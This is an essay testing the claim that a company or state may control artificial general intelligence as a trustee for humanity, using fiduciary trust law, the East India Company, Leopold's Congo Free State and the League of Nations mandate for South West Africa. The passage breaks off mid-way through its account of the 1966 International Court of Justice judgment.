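# Trusteeship for humanity as a justification for national or corporate control of AGI

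## What it means to hold power in trust

Trusteeship for humanity is the claim that a company or state may control a powerful technology, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it will use that power for everyone's benefit rather than its own. In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

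Edmund Burke described political power as a trust in the eighteenth century, and in the twentieth, states governed foreign territories under international agreements that used the same word. A trust is also a common legal arrangement, and courts have spent centuries working out what a trustee owes the beneficiaries. Their rules offer a way to test the claim that a state or company would be justified in controlling AGI as a trustee for humanity.

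### The argument in steps

Companies and governments usually state only parts of the argument. One can reconstruct the whole of it in four steps:

1. AGI will be dangerous, or it will give whoever holds it a decisive advantage.
2. Somebody will hold it first, whatever the rest of us do.
3. We are the safest of the possible holders.
4. We will hold it for everyone.

In its Charter, OpenAI worries about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", says it will try to build safe AGI itself, and wants the result to benefit everyone. It does not claim to be the only fit builder, since it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter about rivals in a 2015 email to Elon Musk, reported in Latsonas's *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026). He suggested that Google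 should not be the one to develop powerful AI, and that a nonprofit structure would let the technology belong to the people.

Any of the steps could fail. AGI might spread so quickly that no first holder gains much from being first. Several rivals can each believe that they are the safest, and at most one of them is right. Even if the claims about danger, a first holder and safety are all true, they show only that the world runs less risk with this holder than with another. They do not show why everybody else should accept an arrangement that leaves them without control of AGI, or what stops the holder from keeping the gains.

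A government or company that claims to hold AGI in trust is promising to hold it for everyone's benefit. That promise depends on its loyalty to humanity as well as its competence, because it could be able to handle AGI safely and still not use it for everyone's benefit.

### A private trust

Suppose a mother leaves $300,000 for her eight-year-old daughter. The girl cannot manage the money, so the will gives it to the mother's brother, with instructions to spend it on the girl's upbringing and schooling and to give her the rest when she turns 21. The mother is the settlor, the person who creates the trust and sets its terms. Her brother is the trustee, who holds the money for someone else's benefit and must not use it for himself. The daughter is the beneficiary.

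The uncle's control of the money comes with duties. He owes his niece loyalty. Under South Carolina's *Section 62-7-802. Duty of loyalty* (2018), for example, a trustee must act "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". He also owes her care, so he breaches his duty if he invests all the money in a friend's restaurant, even if he sincerely expects it to succeed. Lawyers call the duties of loyalty and care that one person owes when acting for another fiduciary duties. And he must account to her, which means keeping records and showing what he did with the money. Places have differed on how much a trustee must tell beneficiaries without being asked. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026) notes that before Oklahoma adopted its uniform trust code, trustees there did not have to send beneficiaries information unprompted.

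Suppose the trust also owns a flat, and the uncle wants to buy it. He would be both seller and buyer, which lawyers call self-dealing. In South Carolina the niece could have the sale undone unless an exception applied, such as permission in her mother's terms or approval from a court. In Oklahoma a trustee must hand over any profit he makes from running the trust, even if he has committed no breach, though he may draw ordinary pay. A court can remove a trustee for a serious breach. Under the removal statute of South Carolina (2026), the settlor, a fellow trustee or the beneficiary can request removal, and the court can also act on its own initiative.

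The English Chancery case *Keech v. Sanford* (1726) shows how strict the ban is. A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for an infant. When the lease was about to expire, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, but the landlord refused because an infant could not bind himself to the covenants. The trustee then took the lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor found no fraud but still ordered him to hand over the lease and the profits. He admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that if trustees could keep leases that landlords refused to renew for a child, few leases would ever be renewed for children.

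The classic American statement of the duty of loyalty is the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928). *The Story of Meinhard v. Salmon*, a book chapter, says the case still shapes how lawyers think about fiduciary duty more than eighty years later. In 1902 Walter Salmon took a twenty-year lease of a hotel on Fifth Avenue. Morton Meinhard put up half the money for converting and running the building in return for 40 per cent of the profits at first and half later. Salmon alone managed the building. In January 1922, less than four months before the lease ended, the property's new owner offered Salmon a much larger project, a lease of the whole tract, renewable for up to eighty years, with a new $3 million building. Salmon signed through a company he controlled without telling Meinhard, who found out in February, after the deal was done.

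The court ruled for Meinhard. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a trustee "is held to something stricter than the morals of the market place". He did not accuse Salmon of meaning to defraud anyone, and he granted that Salmon had made the venture a success and that Meinhard had "already been richly paid". But Salmon had the heavier duty to disclose because he had sole control. The remedy shows that a court can make a manager share the benefit without taking away the management. Salmon kept half the shares in the new company plus one, so that he could go on managing, and Meinhard received the rest.

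Judge Andrews dissented because Meinhard and Salmon were partners in a venture, and no settlor had made either of them a trustee. Citing *Keech*, he accepted that good faith is irrelevant for a real trustee, but he thought that in looser relationships a court should ask whether the parties had dealt fairly. A company that merely announces a duty to the world would have a hard time claiming that it is bound more closely to the world than Salmon was to Meinhard, so it matters whether anybody has actually created a trust.

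### When the beneficiary is the public

Suppose the mother instead leaves the money to relieve hunger in her city. This creates a charitable trust, which serves a public purpose rather than a named person. In *State ex rel. Nixon v. Hutcherson*, a dispute over who could sue to enforce a charitable trust, the court quoted a standard treatise to the effect that the main difference between private and charitable trusts lies in their beneficiaries, and that a private trust is invalid unless its beneficiary can eventually be identified. A charitable trust needs no identifiable beneficiary, so nobody is in the niece's position. If the trustee buys himself a boat while a resident goes hungry, that resident will generally lack standing, the right to bring the complaint before a court.

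Under the common law, an official can sue on behalf of beneficiaries who cannot sue for themselves. In *Attorney General v. Clark* (1896), the court explained that people who form an indefinite class can neither appear in court nor appoint a lawyer, so the attorney general represents them. The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, traces the practice to the English Crown, whose law officers defended subjects unable to defend themselves. A modern state attorney general can investigate a charity, demand documents and go to court, but cannot run the charity or substitute their own judgement for the trustee's on matters that the trust leaves to the trustee.

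Massachusetts law now lets the settlor, the person who founded a charitable trust, sue to enforce it (*Mass. General Laws c.203E § 405*). Previously, only the attorney general could. If the trust names no particular purpose and no way to choose one, the court may pick a purpose based on the settlor's intentions, as far as it can determine them.

### When the beneficiary is humanity

Holding AGI in trust for humanity differs from a charitable trust in several ways, beginning with the settlor. Nobody owned AGI and handed it over. A company builds it with investors' money, or a state builds it with taxes, and the builder then declares whom it is for. A nonprofit AI company is closer to a real trust, because its founders and donors give property for a stated purpose. But they give money and equipment. They could not give power over everyone else's future, because they never had it.

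Some legal theorists have tried to do without an ordinary settlor. *The Private Law State*, by the Berkeley law professor Seth Davis, examines their work, mainly a book by Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent. Criddle and Fox-Decent hold that a state's legal authority rests on entrustment, and that international law entrusts a state with this authority by recognising it as sovereign. Even if this works for states governing their own territory, no comparable act of recognition has entrusted AGI to anyone.

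There is also no court over the trustee. A state attorney general protects charitable assets within that state's jurisdiction, which does little for people in other countries. If the trustee is itself a state, the most accessible courts are its own. Davis describes a case in which the Jicarilla Apache Nation sued the United States, which manages property on behalf of American Indians, for mismanaging the Nation's trust. The Nation wanted the government to disclose information about that management. The Supreme Court declined to apply private fiduciary law to force disclosure, reasoning that the government's public responsibilities set it apart from an ordinary trustee. The Nation lost on this point even though the property was real, the Nation was an identified beneficiary with a lawyer, and the court had jurisdiction.

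The terms of such a trust are also hard to settle. "Use it for everyone" could mean cheap medicine, protected jobs, or military deterrence, and people disagree about all of them. Davis asks whether a member of Congress would be a fiduciary for the voters who elected her, everyone in her district, or the whole people. Each answer rests on contested political premises that fiduciary law cannot supply. He also notes that appellate courts in England and Australia have denied, in influential decisions, that fiduciary duties include any positive duties. On that view, a bare fiduciary duty to humanity might stop a company from exploiting its position without requiring it to share anything. Latsonas compares OpenAI's promise with *Meinhard* and finds it hard to see how a duty so broad could bind at all. I think a duty to humanity can rule out a few monstrous acts but leaves nearly every real decision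 open.

A company or state that holds AGI in trust for humanity is also one of the beneficiaries, because its shareholders or citizens are part of humanity. When they grow rich, the trustee can describe their gains as part of the benefit to all. If an uncle manages his niece's money, by contrast, anyone can tell when he takes some for himself.

These gaps lead to six questions for anyone who claims to hold power in trust:

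1. **Who appointed the trustee?** Without a settlor, the likely answer is that the trustee appointed itself.
2. **Who benefits?** "Humanity" might include future generations, or it might shrink in practice to the trustee's own customers or citizens.
3. **On what terms?** Outsiders need terms definite enough for them to recognise a breach.
4. **May the trustee profit?** Ordinary pay is compatible with a trust. Salmon's secret lease was not.
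5. **Who can enforce the duty?** Somebody needs standing, and a court or other body needs the power to make the trustee obey.
6. **How does the trust end?** The niece turns 21. Humanity has no such birthday, and a trustee who decides when the beneficiaries are ready can stay on indefinitely.

### Consent and good results

A company or state could instead defend its control of AGI by saying that people agreed to it. But the voters who elect a government and the customers who accept terms of service are only part of humanity. Trusteeship is attractive partly because it seems not to need the beneficiary's agreement, since the niece never chose her uncle. Criddle and Fox-Decent take the parent and the minor child as their model for the same reason. Davis replies that the law is divided on whether fiduciary relationships require consent. Some scholars treat them as a kind of contract, which rests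 on consent, and some American courts have denied that parenthood by itself creates a fiduciary relationship. So a would-be trustee cannot settle whether it needs consent by citing trust law.

A government or company could instead justify its control of AGI by the results, arguing that AGI in its hands will cure diseases and make everyone richer. This is a serious defence, because someone who believes that AGI could kill them may reasonably care more about avoiding that than about who appointed the builder. But the defence then depends on the builder's claim that it is the safest holder of AGI, and its promise of loyalty adds nothing to that claim.

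Under trust law, good results don't excuse disloyalty. The infant in *Keech* lost nothing that the trustee could have obtained for him, and Meinhard had done very well. Salmon's side could argue that Meinhard's chance of winning the new lease was worth little, but Cardozo answered that "such a calculus of probabilities is beyond the science of the chancery". Nobody could know what Meinhard would have made of an opportunity that Salmon had hidden from him. AGI would raise the same problem on a larger scale. If its holder gave everyone ten more years of life, people would have good reason to be grateful, but they couldn't tell whether the holder could have given them twenty.

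International lawyers have a version of trusteeship for humanity that attaches duties to power states already have, rather than justifying new power. Benvenisti (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, argues that states are trustees of humanity as well as of their own peoples. At a minimum, they must weigh the interests of foreigners whom their policies affect, give those foreigners a voice, and accommodate them when the state loses nothing by doing so, or in a catastrophe even when it loses something. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, and Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, reads the opinion as support for several parts of his theory.

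He concedes that governments have too often invoked humanity to disguise colonial rule and other illegitimate intervention. He argues that his own theory escapes this charge because it imposes "a limiting set of obligations rather than an enabling one". That reply doesn't work for the argument for controlling AGI, which uses a promise to serve everyone to justify a right to rule over something that affects them all.

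## The East India Company and the Congo Free State: private rulers who claimed a trust

History supports Benvenisti's concession about colonial rule, and some of the rulers concerned were private. In the late eighteenth century the East India Company, a London trading corporation with private shareholders, governed much of India. A century later Leopold II, King of the Belgians, ran the Congo basin as a personal possession. The Company's defenders mostly talked about its legal rights, and it was a critic in Parliament who insisted that it held power for the people it ruled. Leopold claimed a humanitarian purpose from the start, and the states that recognised him put a similar promise into a treaty.

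### Burke's doctrine of trust

In his speech of 1 December 1783 on the East India Bill, which Charles James Fox had introduced as foreign secretary, Burke asked the House of Commons to take the government of India away from the Company. He put the Company's territory at 281,412 square miles, with about 30 million inhabitants. The Company raised about £7 million a year there and commanded 60,000 soldiers. Opponents called the bill an attack on "the chartered rights of men", since the Company held its powers under a charter and had paid for them.

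Burke granted that the Company's rights were genuine and honestly bought. But he denied that they resembled the rights in Magna Carta, which restrained power, because the Company's charter created power and a monopoly. He argued that nobody has a natural right to govern Bengal or to keep other merchants out of it. Such power is artificial and reduces the natural equality of mankind, so its holder must ultimately use it for the benefit of the people under it. That made the Company's power a trust, and Burke held that a trustee's duty to account for himself was "of the very essence of every trust". He also argued that a trust ends when its holder departs substantially from the purposes that justified it.

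The Company was accountable to Parliament because Parliament had granted its power. Burke said that in selling the charter, Parliament had sold "our authority, not our control". The sale even strengthened the case for intervening, since Parliament would be an accomplice if it took the money and ignored the abuse.

Because all governments commit some abuses, he thought taking power away was justified only if the people or interests affected were important and the abuse was great, habitual and incurable in the Company as it then stood.

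The most useful part of Burke's speech for anyone designing a trust is his evidence that the Company could not be reformed. Shareholders elected the directors, and the directors were supposed to control the officials in India. Burke explained how the officials had come to control both the shareholders and the directors. The shares that qualified a man to be a director cost about £2,500 and paid about £160 a year, while a director's son newly arrived in Bengal could sell a single contract for £40,000. So people bought shares for the votes and used the votes to protect men who had made fortunes in India. When the Commons called for the recall of Warren Hastings, the governor-general, the directors investigated for months and resolved to remove him. Without looking at a single paper, the shareholders then ordered the directors to rescind the resolution.

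Burke's doctrine gave Indians no say. The Company was to use its power for their benefit but answer to a Parliament they did not elect. Parliament would play roughly the part that an attorney general plays for a charitable trust, except that it had also granted the power and had a financial interest in the result. Burke also named the Mughal emperor as a grantor. The Company held its title in India under the emperor's charter and had promised him £260,000 a year, a promise Burke accused it of breaking. The emperor had as good a claim as Parliament to an account of how the Company used its power, but he had no means of getting one.

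Burke admitted that Parliament's authority was also a trust. He named no court above Parliament that could enforce that trust, and relied instead on the judgement of the world.

### Fox's bill and Pitt's Act

Fox's bill would have moved the Company's affairs from its directors to commissioners whom Parliament named in the bill. They would have served four years, and either House could have judged whether they had misbehaved. Burke compared this to the tenure of judges and wanted the commissioners secure enough that nobody could whisper them out of their duty. The title, as printed with Fox's *Substance of the speech of the Right Honourable Charles James Fox*, gave the bill's purpose as managing the Company's affairs "for the benefit of the proprietors, and of the public". The proprietors were the shareholders, and the title did not mention the people of India.

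Opponents expected Fox to fill the commission with his political friends, who would then control jobs and money in India no matter who governed in London. Burke replied that a minister could not be expected to appoint his enemies and that the Commons would never tolerate unfit names. This was a weak answer to people who feared that Fox's majority in the Commons would tolerate them. The bill passed the Commons, but George III let the peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy, and the Lords rejected it on 17 December by 95 votes to 76. The king dismissed the government the next day and made William Pitt the Younger prime minister. Burke had complained that the bill's opponents were silent about the welfare of Indians, and the way it was defeated supports his complaint, since the fight was mostly over who in Britain would gain power.

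Pitt's Act of 1784 left the Company in place and put ministers over it. A new Board of Control, which included a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer, could see the Company's papers and direct its civil, military and revenue policy in India. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. Shareholders could no longer overturn decisions that the Board had approved, so they could not protect an official in the way they had saved Hastings. The Act also set up a special court to try people accused of offences in India.

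Burke had attacked this kind of plan before it was adopted. He said that leaving the directors in charge under new regulations was like making the wolf guardian of the sheep and fitting it with a muzzle that opened only an inch or two. He predicted that joint control would soon break down, and that either the directors would become clerks or the ministers would leave everything to them. The arrangement lasted more than seventy years, longer than he had expected.

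One reason may be that Parliament renewed the Company's charter only for fixed terms, so the Company had to keep seeking renewal. In 1813 Parliament gave it another twenty years but opened most of the trade with India to competitors. In 1858, after a great rebellion in India, Parliament transferred rule from the Company to the Crown over the objections of John Stuart Mill, a senior Company official who defended ruling other peoples for their improvement.

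### The trial of Warren Hastings

Parliament also tried to punish an individual. In 1787 the Commons impeached Hastings, sending him for trial before the House of Lords, where Burke led the prosecution.

One of the main charges concerned Benares. In 1781 Hastings, who needed money for the Company, set out to fine the local raja, Chait Singh, £400,000 to £500,000 for alleged disloyalty. He wrote that he meant to draw from the raja's guilt "the means of relief to the Company's distresses". Hastings had a conflict of interest, because he was judging the offence on behalf of the Company, which would collect the fine. The raja lost his throne, and the Company's soldiers besieged the castle where his mother was living and plundered her household as it left. The soldiers shared about £200,000, and the Company got nothing. When Burke described the old woman's expulsion to the Commons in 1783, some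 of the younger members laughed.

Hastings claimed the kind of sovereign authority that Indian rulers had exercised. Burke answered that Parliament had no such power to give. An Act of 1773 had in any case given authority to the majority of a council, and Hastings had gone to Benares without a recorded council decision to fine or depose anyone. The Act had set a limit that outsiders could check, so this charge did not depend on a vague duty to govern well.

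The Company's conduct was hard to check from London. Provincial councils in Bengal had once recorded their reasons and disagreements, so a diligent reader in London could form some idea of what was happening there. Hastings replaced them with a committee in Calcutta that did not have to record dissents. Witnesses were also hard to find. Burke said that the Company had ruined officials who exposed corruption, and that Indians had stopped complaining after British judges hanged Nandakumar, who had accused Hastings. The judges had convicted Nandakumar of forgery, and whether Hastings had any hand in the case is still disputed. Even if he had none, few people would have risked making accusations after an accuser was hanged.

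The people judging the Company also had ties to those who had profited from it. Young men made their fortunes in India and left before they faced the consequences. Burke told the Commons that in England these men married into members' families, entered Parliament and lent money to landowners, until almost every house in the kingdom had some interest in keeping things as they were.

The trial opened in 1788 and sat only intermittently. In 1795, fourteen years after the events at Benares, the Lords acquitted Hastings on every charge. The verdict does not settle whether he had been a loyal trustee. Burke overstated his case, claiming for instance that the Company had broken every treaty it ever made, and a prosecutor who does that can lose even where he is partly right. But even a conviction would have come too late to do much for Benares. Impeachment could only punish Hastings, and it gave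 the people he had governed no way to recover what they had lost.

### Leopold's association and the Berlin Act

Leopold wanted a colony long before he became king in 1865, but most Belgian politicians thought colonies costly and risky, so he pursued one as a private venture. In 1876 he hosted a geographical conference in Brussels and founded the International African Association, which he presented as a scientific and humanitarian body that would explore central Africa and fight slavery. The next year he wrote in a private letter that he did not want to miss "a slice of this magnificent African cake". He hired the explorer Henry Morton Stanley to build stations along the Congo River and obtain treaties from local rulers. He then moved the venture into another body, the International Association of the Congo, and asked governments to recognise it as a state.

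They agreed for their own reasons, as Leopold offered free trade and a Congo in his hands would separate the British from the French. Fourteen states attended the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885, and its main aim was freedom of trade and shipping, according to the German Foreign Office's archive page *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*. No ruler from the Congo basin took part. During the conference the European powers recognised Leopold's association, and he became sovereign of a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium.

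The treaty that came out of the conference opens with the wish to further "the moral and material well-being of the native populations", according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database. Under Article 6 in the same text, every power with sovereign rights or influence in the region undertook to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", improve their conditions and help suppress slavery. Article 5, in the extracts published as *The Berlin Conference*, was much more definite. It barred any power ruling in the region from granting a monopoly or favour in matters of trade.

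If recognition by other states entrusts a ruler with authority, as Criddle and Fox-Decent hold, Leopold had a strong claim to have been entrusted with the Congo. The great powers had recognised him, a treaty named the people he was supposed to help, and at least one term was precise enough for outsiders to tell when it was breached.

Leopold had no supervisor, though. The Berlin Act required no reports on the welfare of the Congolese and created no inspectors, and no court could hear their complaints. The Act provided for an international commission, mainly to oversee navigation, and governments in a dispute could agree to ask for its help, but the states never set it up. Signatories could protest but were not required to. Belgium's parliament could not step in either, because the Congo Free State was a separate country with the same king, who ruled it without a parliament.

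### The rubber regime

The new state nearly went bankrupt. Then, around 1890, the inflatable tyre created a boom in demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo's forests. In decrees of 1891 and 1892, Leopold declared that all "vacant" land, about 99 per cent of the country, belonged to the state, along with everything that grew on it. He kept part of it for himself and leased much of the rest to private companies. This looks like the monopoly that Article 5 forbade. Leopold's defenders replied that the state was only collecting the produce of its own property, and there was no tribunal that could reject this defence.

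Officials and companies imposed rubber quotas as a tax on labour. In the territory of one large company, each man normally owed three to four kilos of dried rubber a fortnight. As the vines near the villages ran out, men walked further to find more, and an official in one district estimated that they needed to spend about 24 days a month in the forest. Soldiers burned villages that refused, and agents took wives, children and chiefs hostage until the rubber came in. One post's records list 44 chiefs in its prison in July 1902.

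Leopold's officers kept strict account of ammunition and rubber, and the severed hands that made the Congo notorious came out of this accounting. The officers suspected soldiers of wasting cartridges on hunting, so they demanded a hand for each bullet as proof that it had killed someone. Some soldiers cut hands from living people to make up the number. Historians such as Jean Stengers and David Van Reybrouck doubt that the state maimed living people as a regular punishment for missing quotas, though many readers of the time came to believe it did.

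Revenue from the Congo Free State's lands rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901. Leopold made about 70 million francs between 1896 and 1905, a profit that a private trustee would have had to hand over to the beneficiaries.

### Exposure and annexation

In 1890, George Washington Williams, an American who had visited the Congo, published an open letter to Leopold about the abuses there. Missionaries supplied more testimony over the following years. Leopold responded by creating a supervisory body, the Commission for the Protection of Natives, made up of missionaries. It achieved little, and he was free to ignore it.

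The most effective campaigner was Edmund Morel, who had worked for a Liverpool shipping line. He noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying guns and ammunition, but very little that could have paid for the cargo. He inferred forced labour from the trade figures and spent the next decade proving it in newspapers, pamphlets and books. Leopold paid for his own press campaign.

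In May 1903 the House of Commons passed a resolution condemning the Free State, and the British consul, Roger Casement, went upriver to investigate. His *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (1904) contains eyewitness accounts of killings, mutilations and beatings. The government presented the report to the Commons on 11 February 1904, according to that day's parliamentary record. Parliament could publish the evidence but had no authority over Leopold.

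Leopold then appointed a commission of inquiry, which confirmed the atrocities. Bevernage (2018) describes how some later writers treated its report as making denial impossible, and even as a direct cause of the Free State's fall. If they are right, Leopold's own appointees did what no treaty body could, but they reported after years of outside pressure, when few people would have believed a whitewash.

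Belgium annexed the Congo on 15 November 1908. Morel's Congo Reform Association had asked for annexation because it opposed Leopold's methods but accepted colonial rule. Conditions improved considerably, though many of the old officials stayed and a new tax pushed Congolese men into working for Europeans. Leopold did not have to give up his gains, and Belgium agreed to pay him 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices. More than a century later, Belgium's parliament set up a commission on the country's colonial past. Van Beurden and Mathys report that its mandate expired in December 2022 without immediate tangible results.

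### How many people died

The Congo's first census came in 1924, so every estimate of the population loss depends on a guess about the population in 1885. Modern estimates of the loss range from 1.2 million to 10 million.

The journalist and historian Adam Hochschild arrived at the high figure by combining the 1924 census count of about 10 million people with a Belgian commission's 1919 judgement that roughly half the population had perished, which implied an original population of 20 million. Had the population fallen by a quarter instead, the same census would imply a loss of a little over 3 million. The historian Jan Vansina once accepted the figure of one half but later abandoned it. He found that the Kuba people grew in number until about 1900 and then declined by a quarter by 1919, mainly through sickness, and he warned against extending figures from the rubber districts to the whole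 country.

In *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, Sanderson worked backwards from later population data to 1885. In 2020 he concluded that a fall of one to five million was demographically possible and that the lower end was the most reasonable.

These figures measure population decline, which includes births that never happened as well as deaths. Disease killed far more people than soldiers did. Leopold's officials used this as a defence, but it is only a partial one, because men who spent most of the month gathering rubber could not clear fields, hungry people died more easily of infections, and soldiers carried diseases between districts.

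*The Crime of the Congo* (2023), a book chapter, examines whether this was genocide. Historians generally agree that Leopold never had a policy of extermination, since he needed the labour. The answer matters less for judging him as a trustee than it does in criminal law, because he had promised to preserve these people and improve their lives, and he broke that promise whether or not he wanted any of them to die.

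### Parliament and the campaigners

Parliament could rewrite the Company's charter, read its letters, try its officials and finally abolish its rule without the Company's permission. Parliament used these powers slowly and often for its own reasons. Burke himself reminded the Commons that the Company's mismanagement had already cost the British treasury a million pounds.

Leopold's critics had no power to summon officials or inspect the accounts. They needed missionaries who would talk, a British government willing to send a consul, and a state, Belgium, with a legal way to take over the territory. Even then, Belgium did not annex it until eighteen years after Williams's letter.

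Their victory is weak evidence that publicity can replace legal control, because they won against a ruler whose soldiers were cutting off hands. Newspaper readers in Manchester or Boston could see that this was wrong without knowing any trust law. A ruler who governed mildly and kept half the proceeds would have been just as disloyal under the rule in *Keech*, but crowds would probably not have filled town halls to protest against him. Publicity also depends on someone getting in to look, and both Hastings and Leopold had considerable control over what the outside world could learn.

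Parliament handed India to the Crown and Leopold handed the Congo to Belgium, but neither Indians nor Congolese chose their new rulers. When the victors of the First World War divided Germany's colonies, they called the government of such territories a "sacred trust", and this time they appointed the League of Nations to supervise the trustees.

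## South West Africa: a mandate its holder refused to give up

Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, covered the territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost in the war. The text in the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations* describes their inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and calls their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would govern the territories on the League's behalf as mandatories. Unlike the Berlin Act, the Covenant promised "securities for the performance of this trust".

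The article was a compromise between President Wilson, who had at first wanted the League to govern the territories itself, and some of the British dominions, which wanted to annex the German colonies they had captured. Koo (1966), a judge who had attended the peace conference as a Chinese delegate almost half a century earlier, recalled in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Wellington Koo* that the quarrel threatened for a time to break up the conference.

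The compromise produced three classes of mandate. Class A covered former Ottoman lands such as Syria and Iraq, which Article 22 provisionally recognised as independent nations that needed advice. The inhabitants' wishes were supposed to be a principal consideration in choosing the mandatory. Britain and France nevertheless divided the lands between themselves, although many Syrians had told an American commission in 1919 that they did not want France. In Class B territories, such as Tanganyika, the mandatory governed directly but had to suppress the slave trade, respect freedom of conscience and give other League members equal access to trade. Class C covered South West Africa and some Pacific islands, which the mandatory could govern under its own laws as if they were part of its territory, subject to safeguards for the inhabitants. Article 22 set no date for the end of any mandate.

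### What the Mandates Commission could do

Each mandatory power had to send the League's Council an annual report. The Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts who sat in a personal capacity, examined the reports and advised the Council. The Commission could not give orders and did not visit the territories.

From 1923 the inhabitants could also petition the League, but only through the mandatory, which added its own comments. A farmer who accused an official of taking his land therefore had to hand the accusation to that official's government. The Commission did not hear petitioners in person. The United Nations later received petitions directly and sent missions to the territories it supervised.

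The mandatory had a seat on the Council when the Council discussed its mandate, and the Council's decisions normally had to be unanimous. In the private trust described earlier, this would be like giving the uncle a vote on whether he had cheated his niece.

In *The Guardians* (2015), the historian Susan Pedersen finds that the mandatory powers governed their mandates much as they governed their other colonies. The League could not make them govern differently, but it could make them claim publicly that they did, before experts who had read their reports. Critics could then quote these claims, and governments got practice in defending themselves.

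South West Africa shows both the use and the limits of this publicity. South African troops took the territory from Germany in 1915. In 1918 an official report published in London collected African testimony about German rule, including the killing of most of the Herero people between 1904 and 1908. The testimony supported the case that Germany was unfit to regain the colony, and the mandate went to South Africa in December 1920. Six years later the territory's legislature, which only white settlers elected, resolved to destroy copies of the report because it embarrassed the German settlers, whose support South Africa now wanted.

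In 1922 South Africa's administrator, Gysbert Hofmeyr, sent about 400 men and two aircraft against the Bondelswarts, a small Nama community that had resisted a tax on the dogs they used for hunting. About a hundred people died, including women and children. Haiti's delegate, Dantès Bellegarde, raised the attack in the League's Assembly, and the Mandates Commission questioned South Africa's representatives the next year. Several members were sharply critical, but the Commission had only South African documents to work from and could not punish anyone, and Hofmeyr stayed in office until 1926.

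The Commission had more success on the seemingly more abstract question of sovereignty. In 1926 South Africa signed a border agreement with Portugal in which it claimed sovereignty over South West Africa. The Commission objected for several years, the Council supported it, and South Africa eventually backed down. This did little for people living in the territory at the time, but it kept South West Africa legally separate from South Africa. Without that separation, the later court cases would have had little legal basis.

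### South Africa refuses trusteeship

At its last session, in April 1946, the League's Assembly noted that the countries holding mandates intended to keep governing in accordance with them until they agreed on other arrangements with the United Nations. UN members expected the remaining mandates to move into the UN's new trusteeship system.

South Africa asked the UN to let it absorb the territory. It reported that a large majority of the Africans it had consulted were in favour, but it had consulted them mainly through chiefs and without a secret ballot. Herero leaders opposed the plan, and an Anglican priest, Michael Scott, carried their petition to New York. The General Assembly rejected the request. South Africa then refused to place the territory under trusteeship, and in 1949 it stopped sending reports. It came to argue that the mandate had lapsed when the League dissolved and that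 South Africa was accountable to nobody for the territory.

In December 1949 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and in July 1950 the Court advised that the mandate had survived. South Africa's only right to govern the territory came from the mandate, so it could not keep that right while denying the duties attached to it. It still had to report and forward petitions, now to the UN. Two judges, Arnold McNair and John Read, disagreed that supervision had passed to the UN. South Africa could not change the territory's status on its own, but a majority held that the UN Charter did not oblige it to accept trusteeship.

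The opinion left South Africa in place as trustee, with the same duties, under UN supervision that it refused to recognise. Advisory opinions do not bind states, so South Africa ignored this one. Its opponents needed a binding judgment, which only a state could seek, because neither the UN nor the people of a territory can sue in the Court.

### The case brought by Ethiopia and Liberia

Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa on 4 November 1960. They argued that it had broken the mandate by practising apartheid, its system of racial segregation, in the territory and by failing to promote the inhabitants' well-being "to the utmost", as the mandate required. They also accused it of building military bases, withholding reports and petitions, and trying to change the mandate without the UN's consent.

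They relied on Article 7 of the mandate, in which South Africa had agreed that "any dispute whatever" with another League member over the mandate's provisions would go to the League's court if negotiation failed. The International Court, which had replaced that court, ruled by eight votes to seven in 1962 that it could hear the case. According to *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Jessup* (1966), it then held 99 public sessions and heard 14 witnesses, all called by South Africa.

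On 18 July 1966 the Court rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's claims without deciding whether South Africa had broken the mandate, or even whether the mandate still existed. The fourteen judges had split evenly, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, broke the tie with a second vote against the claims.

Six of the seven judges on Spender's side had voted against hearing the case in 1962, when they lost by one vote. One judge from the 1962 majority had since died and another had fallen ill. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, who had joined the Court after the 1962 ruling, did not sit either. Langa's openly partisan *South West Africa* attributes Khan's absence to pressure from Spender.

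### The majority's argument

In *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* (1966), the majority of the International Court of Justice based its reasoning on whom South Africa owed its duties to. A few terms in the mandates gave League members rights of their own. In the mandate for South West Africa, the only such term let members' missionaries enter and work in the territory, and a member could go to court if South Africa kept its missionaries out. The other terms governed South Africa's treatment of the inhabitants, and the majority held that South Africa owed these duties to the League alone.

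They based this on the design of the mandate system. South Africa governed "on behalf of the League" and reported to the Council, the only body it had to satisfy. Changes to the mandate needed only the Council's consent. A member state could complain in the League's Assembly, but it had no right to demand an explanation directly from the mandatory. If every member had held that right, a mandatory might have had to answer to 40 or 50 governments that wanted different things, even when the Council was satisfied.

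The majority replied that the clause covering "any dispute whatever" let states bring cases to the court but did not itself give them a legal claim. The treaties protecting minorities in Europe, which the peacemakers drafted at about the same time, expressly let members of the League's Council take a government to court over its treatment of its own people, and the mandates contained nothing comparable. In the League's 27 years, the only dispute to reach its court under one of the mandates' clauses concerned a Greek businessman's concessions in Palestine.

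Ethiopia and Liberia also argued that because the welfare of these peoples was a sacred trust of civilisation, every civilised state had an interest in enforcing it. The majority agreed that states had an interest, but only a moral or political one. They held that the trust was an ideal, and that its legal content consisted of the rules the League had adopted to carry it out. They said the principle had "no residual juridical content" that could produce further rights.

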